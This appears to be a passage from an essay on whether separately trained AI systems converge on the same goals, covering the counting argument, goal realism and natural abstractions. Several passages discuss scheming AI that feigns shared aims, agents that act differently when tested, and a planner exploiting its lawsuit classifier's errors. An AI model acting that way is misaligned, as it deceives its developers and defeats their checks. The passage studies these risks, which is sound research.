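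These objections weaken claims about what a single system wants more than they weaken claims about convergence. To compare two agents, an experimenter can give both the same choices and count how often they agree, without deciding whether either is pursuing cheese or yellow things. Brown and Young's table of choices works this way. The result still depends on which choices the experimenter includes, and it can mislead if an agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues give this as a reason to examine internals too, since a system with the wrong goal might behave well to serve that goal.

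### Whether networks have inner goals

The same dispute appears in the debate over scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue others. In a report on scheming, Joe Carlsmith sets out the counting argument, which starts from the idea that many different goals could lead a system to scheme, while only a few would make it behave well without scheming. If so, training should tend to produce schemers, other things being equal.

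Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Nearly all functions that correctly answer 992 addition problems give wrong answers to other sums, yet a network trained on 992 such problems generalised to new ones. We can infer little from the number of possible outcomes unless we know how probable each one is.

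The same counting would suggest that separately trained models almost never end up with the same goal. As with two-way splits, the chance that two agents share a goal is Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of goal i. With 1,000 equally likely goals, this is 0.001. If one of the 1,000 has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest, it is 0.81. Maze agents trained with different random seeds have sometimes agreed and sometimes split about evenly.

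Belrose and Pope also argue against what they call goal realism, the view that a system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. In the clearest version of this view, a network has a "goal slot" whose contents could be replaced, and the rest of the network would pursue the new goal just as well. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because the network would have to keep information and skills it never needs for its actual task. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way to classify patterns of behaviour. Belrose later explained that the case against goal realism was a fallback, which matters only to readers who still accept some form of counting argument.

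They argue that even when a system contains an explicit inner objective, the system as a whole need not pursue it. They imagine a program that plans hospital operations. A language model proposes N plans, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a small N, the result depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose. With a very large N, the program would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. The program would be unlikely to blackmail the hospital to avoid lawsuits in either case.

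Some of the networks studied so far fit this description. The Sokoban agent favours short routes because they connect sooner, without representing "short" as an aim. The chess network can represent a winning line and then play a different move. An experimenter who treated one internal component of either network as its goal would misjudge what the network does.

Critics have answered both parts of the essay. In its comments, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended versions of the counting argument that do not treat all goals as equally likely, and some commenters would weight goals by how simple they are. An argument weighted this way no longer implies that networks fail to generalise, but it depends on how simple different goals are for a real network, which nobody has measured well.

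A reductionist also need not base goals on behaviour, since a goal could instead be reduced to a mechanism inside the system. Belrose and Pope concede this, but respond that a goal cannot change unless behaviour changes in some possible situation. That is plausible, but it does not make goals unreadable. In a given environment, a network's behaviour in every situation depends on its weights, so any change of goal must also involve a change in the weights.

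A system can develop separate parts without anyone designing them. Evolution selected animals as wholes, yet they have distinct organs. The maze network and the driving agents also had partly separable stages for perception and control. These stages are far from interchangeable goal slots, but they suggest that the difference between two agents' goals can sometimes be confined to part of a network, where an experimenter could look for it.

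### Natural abstractions and values

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the most ambitious claim about convergence. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a system but keeps the information that matters to other parts of the world. To predict how one gear will turn another, for example, we need the first gear's angle of rotation but not the positions of its atoms. The hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries, that the concepts people use in everyday life are among them, and that many kinds of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones.

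Wentworth does not claim that this settles what a machine will value. He thinks it very likely that the things humans care about are natural abstractions, and he once put the probability at 85 per cent or more. He is less certain that human values are themselves natural abstractions, mainly because values can differ so much between cultures. In the rooms example, the natural abstractions would be cheese and lamps, which A and B share, and the values would be the weights, which are (1, 0) for one and (−1, 0) for the other.

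Even if human values were a natural abstraction, a machine could learn them without adopting them. Similarly, B could predict A's choices perfectly by reversing its own scores and still avoid cheese.

Other critics doubt that the concepts themselves are so universal. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares them to the body shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under the same demands of fast swimming. The resemblance depends on both animals having a backbone. Squid live in the same water but have no backbone, and they look quite different. By analogy, we should expect learners to share abstractions when their surroundings, design and training are similar. Almost any learner might form concepts of arithmetic and solid objects, but perhaps only those that learn from human data would form concepts of money or promises.

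Concepts that agree on ordinary cases can also differ on inputs altered to fool a model. An image classifier usually recognises an apple as people do, but a barely visible change to the picture can make it label the apple a toaster. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes work by Fort and colleagues in which classifiers learned human-like concepts only when trained to give consistent answers about the same picture at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers required changes that people could recognise, such as giving an elephant green skin and spikes to make it a dinosaur.

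The essay applies this to goodness. An AI system's concept of what is good might match ours in every case we check and still differ in the situations a powerful system would bring about. Suppose an outcome scores x under one concept and x − x²/100 under another. At x = 5 the scores are 5 and 4.75, so the concepts look nearly the same. But if a system used the first concept and pushed x up to 100, the outcome would score 100 under the first and zero under the second.

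One commenter objects that the most important demands on a learner, predicting well and using time and memory efficiently, apply to nearly all learners, which would make shared concepts less fragile than the essay suggests. But the same commenter guesses that "good" is not a natural abstraction. Another commenter distinguishes moral concepts from moral instincts. People understand both complete selfishness and complete altruism, though hardly anyone is motivated entirely by either. Two AI systems could likewise share a concept of goodness but differ in how strongly it influences their actions.
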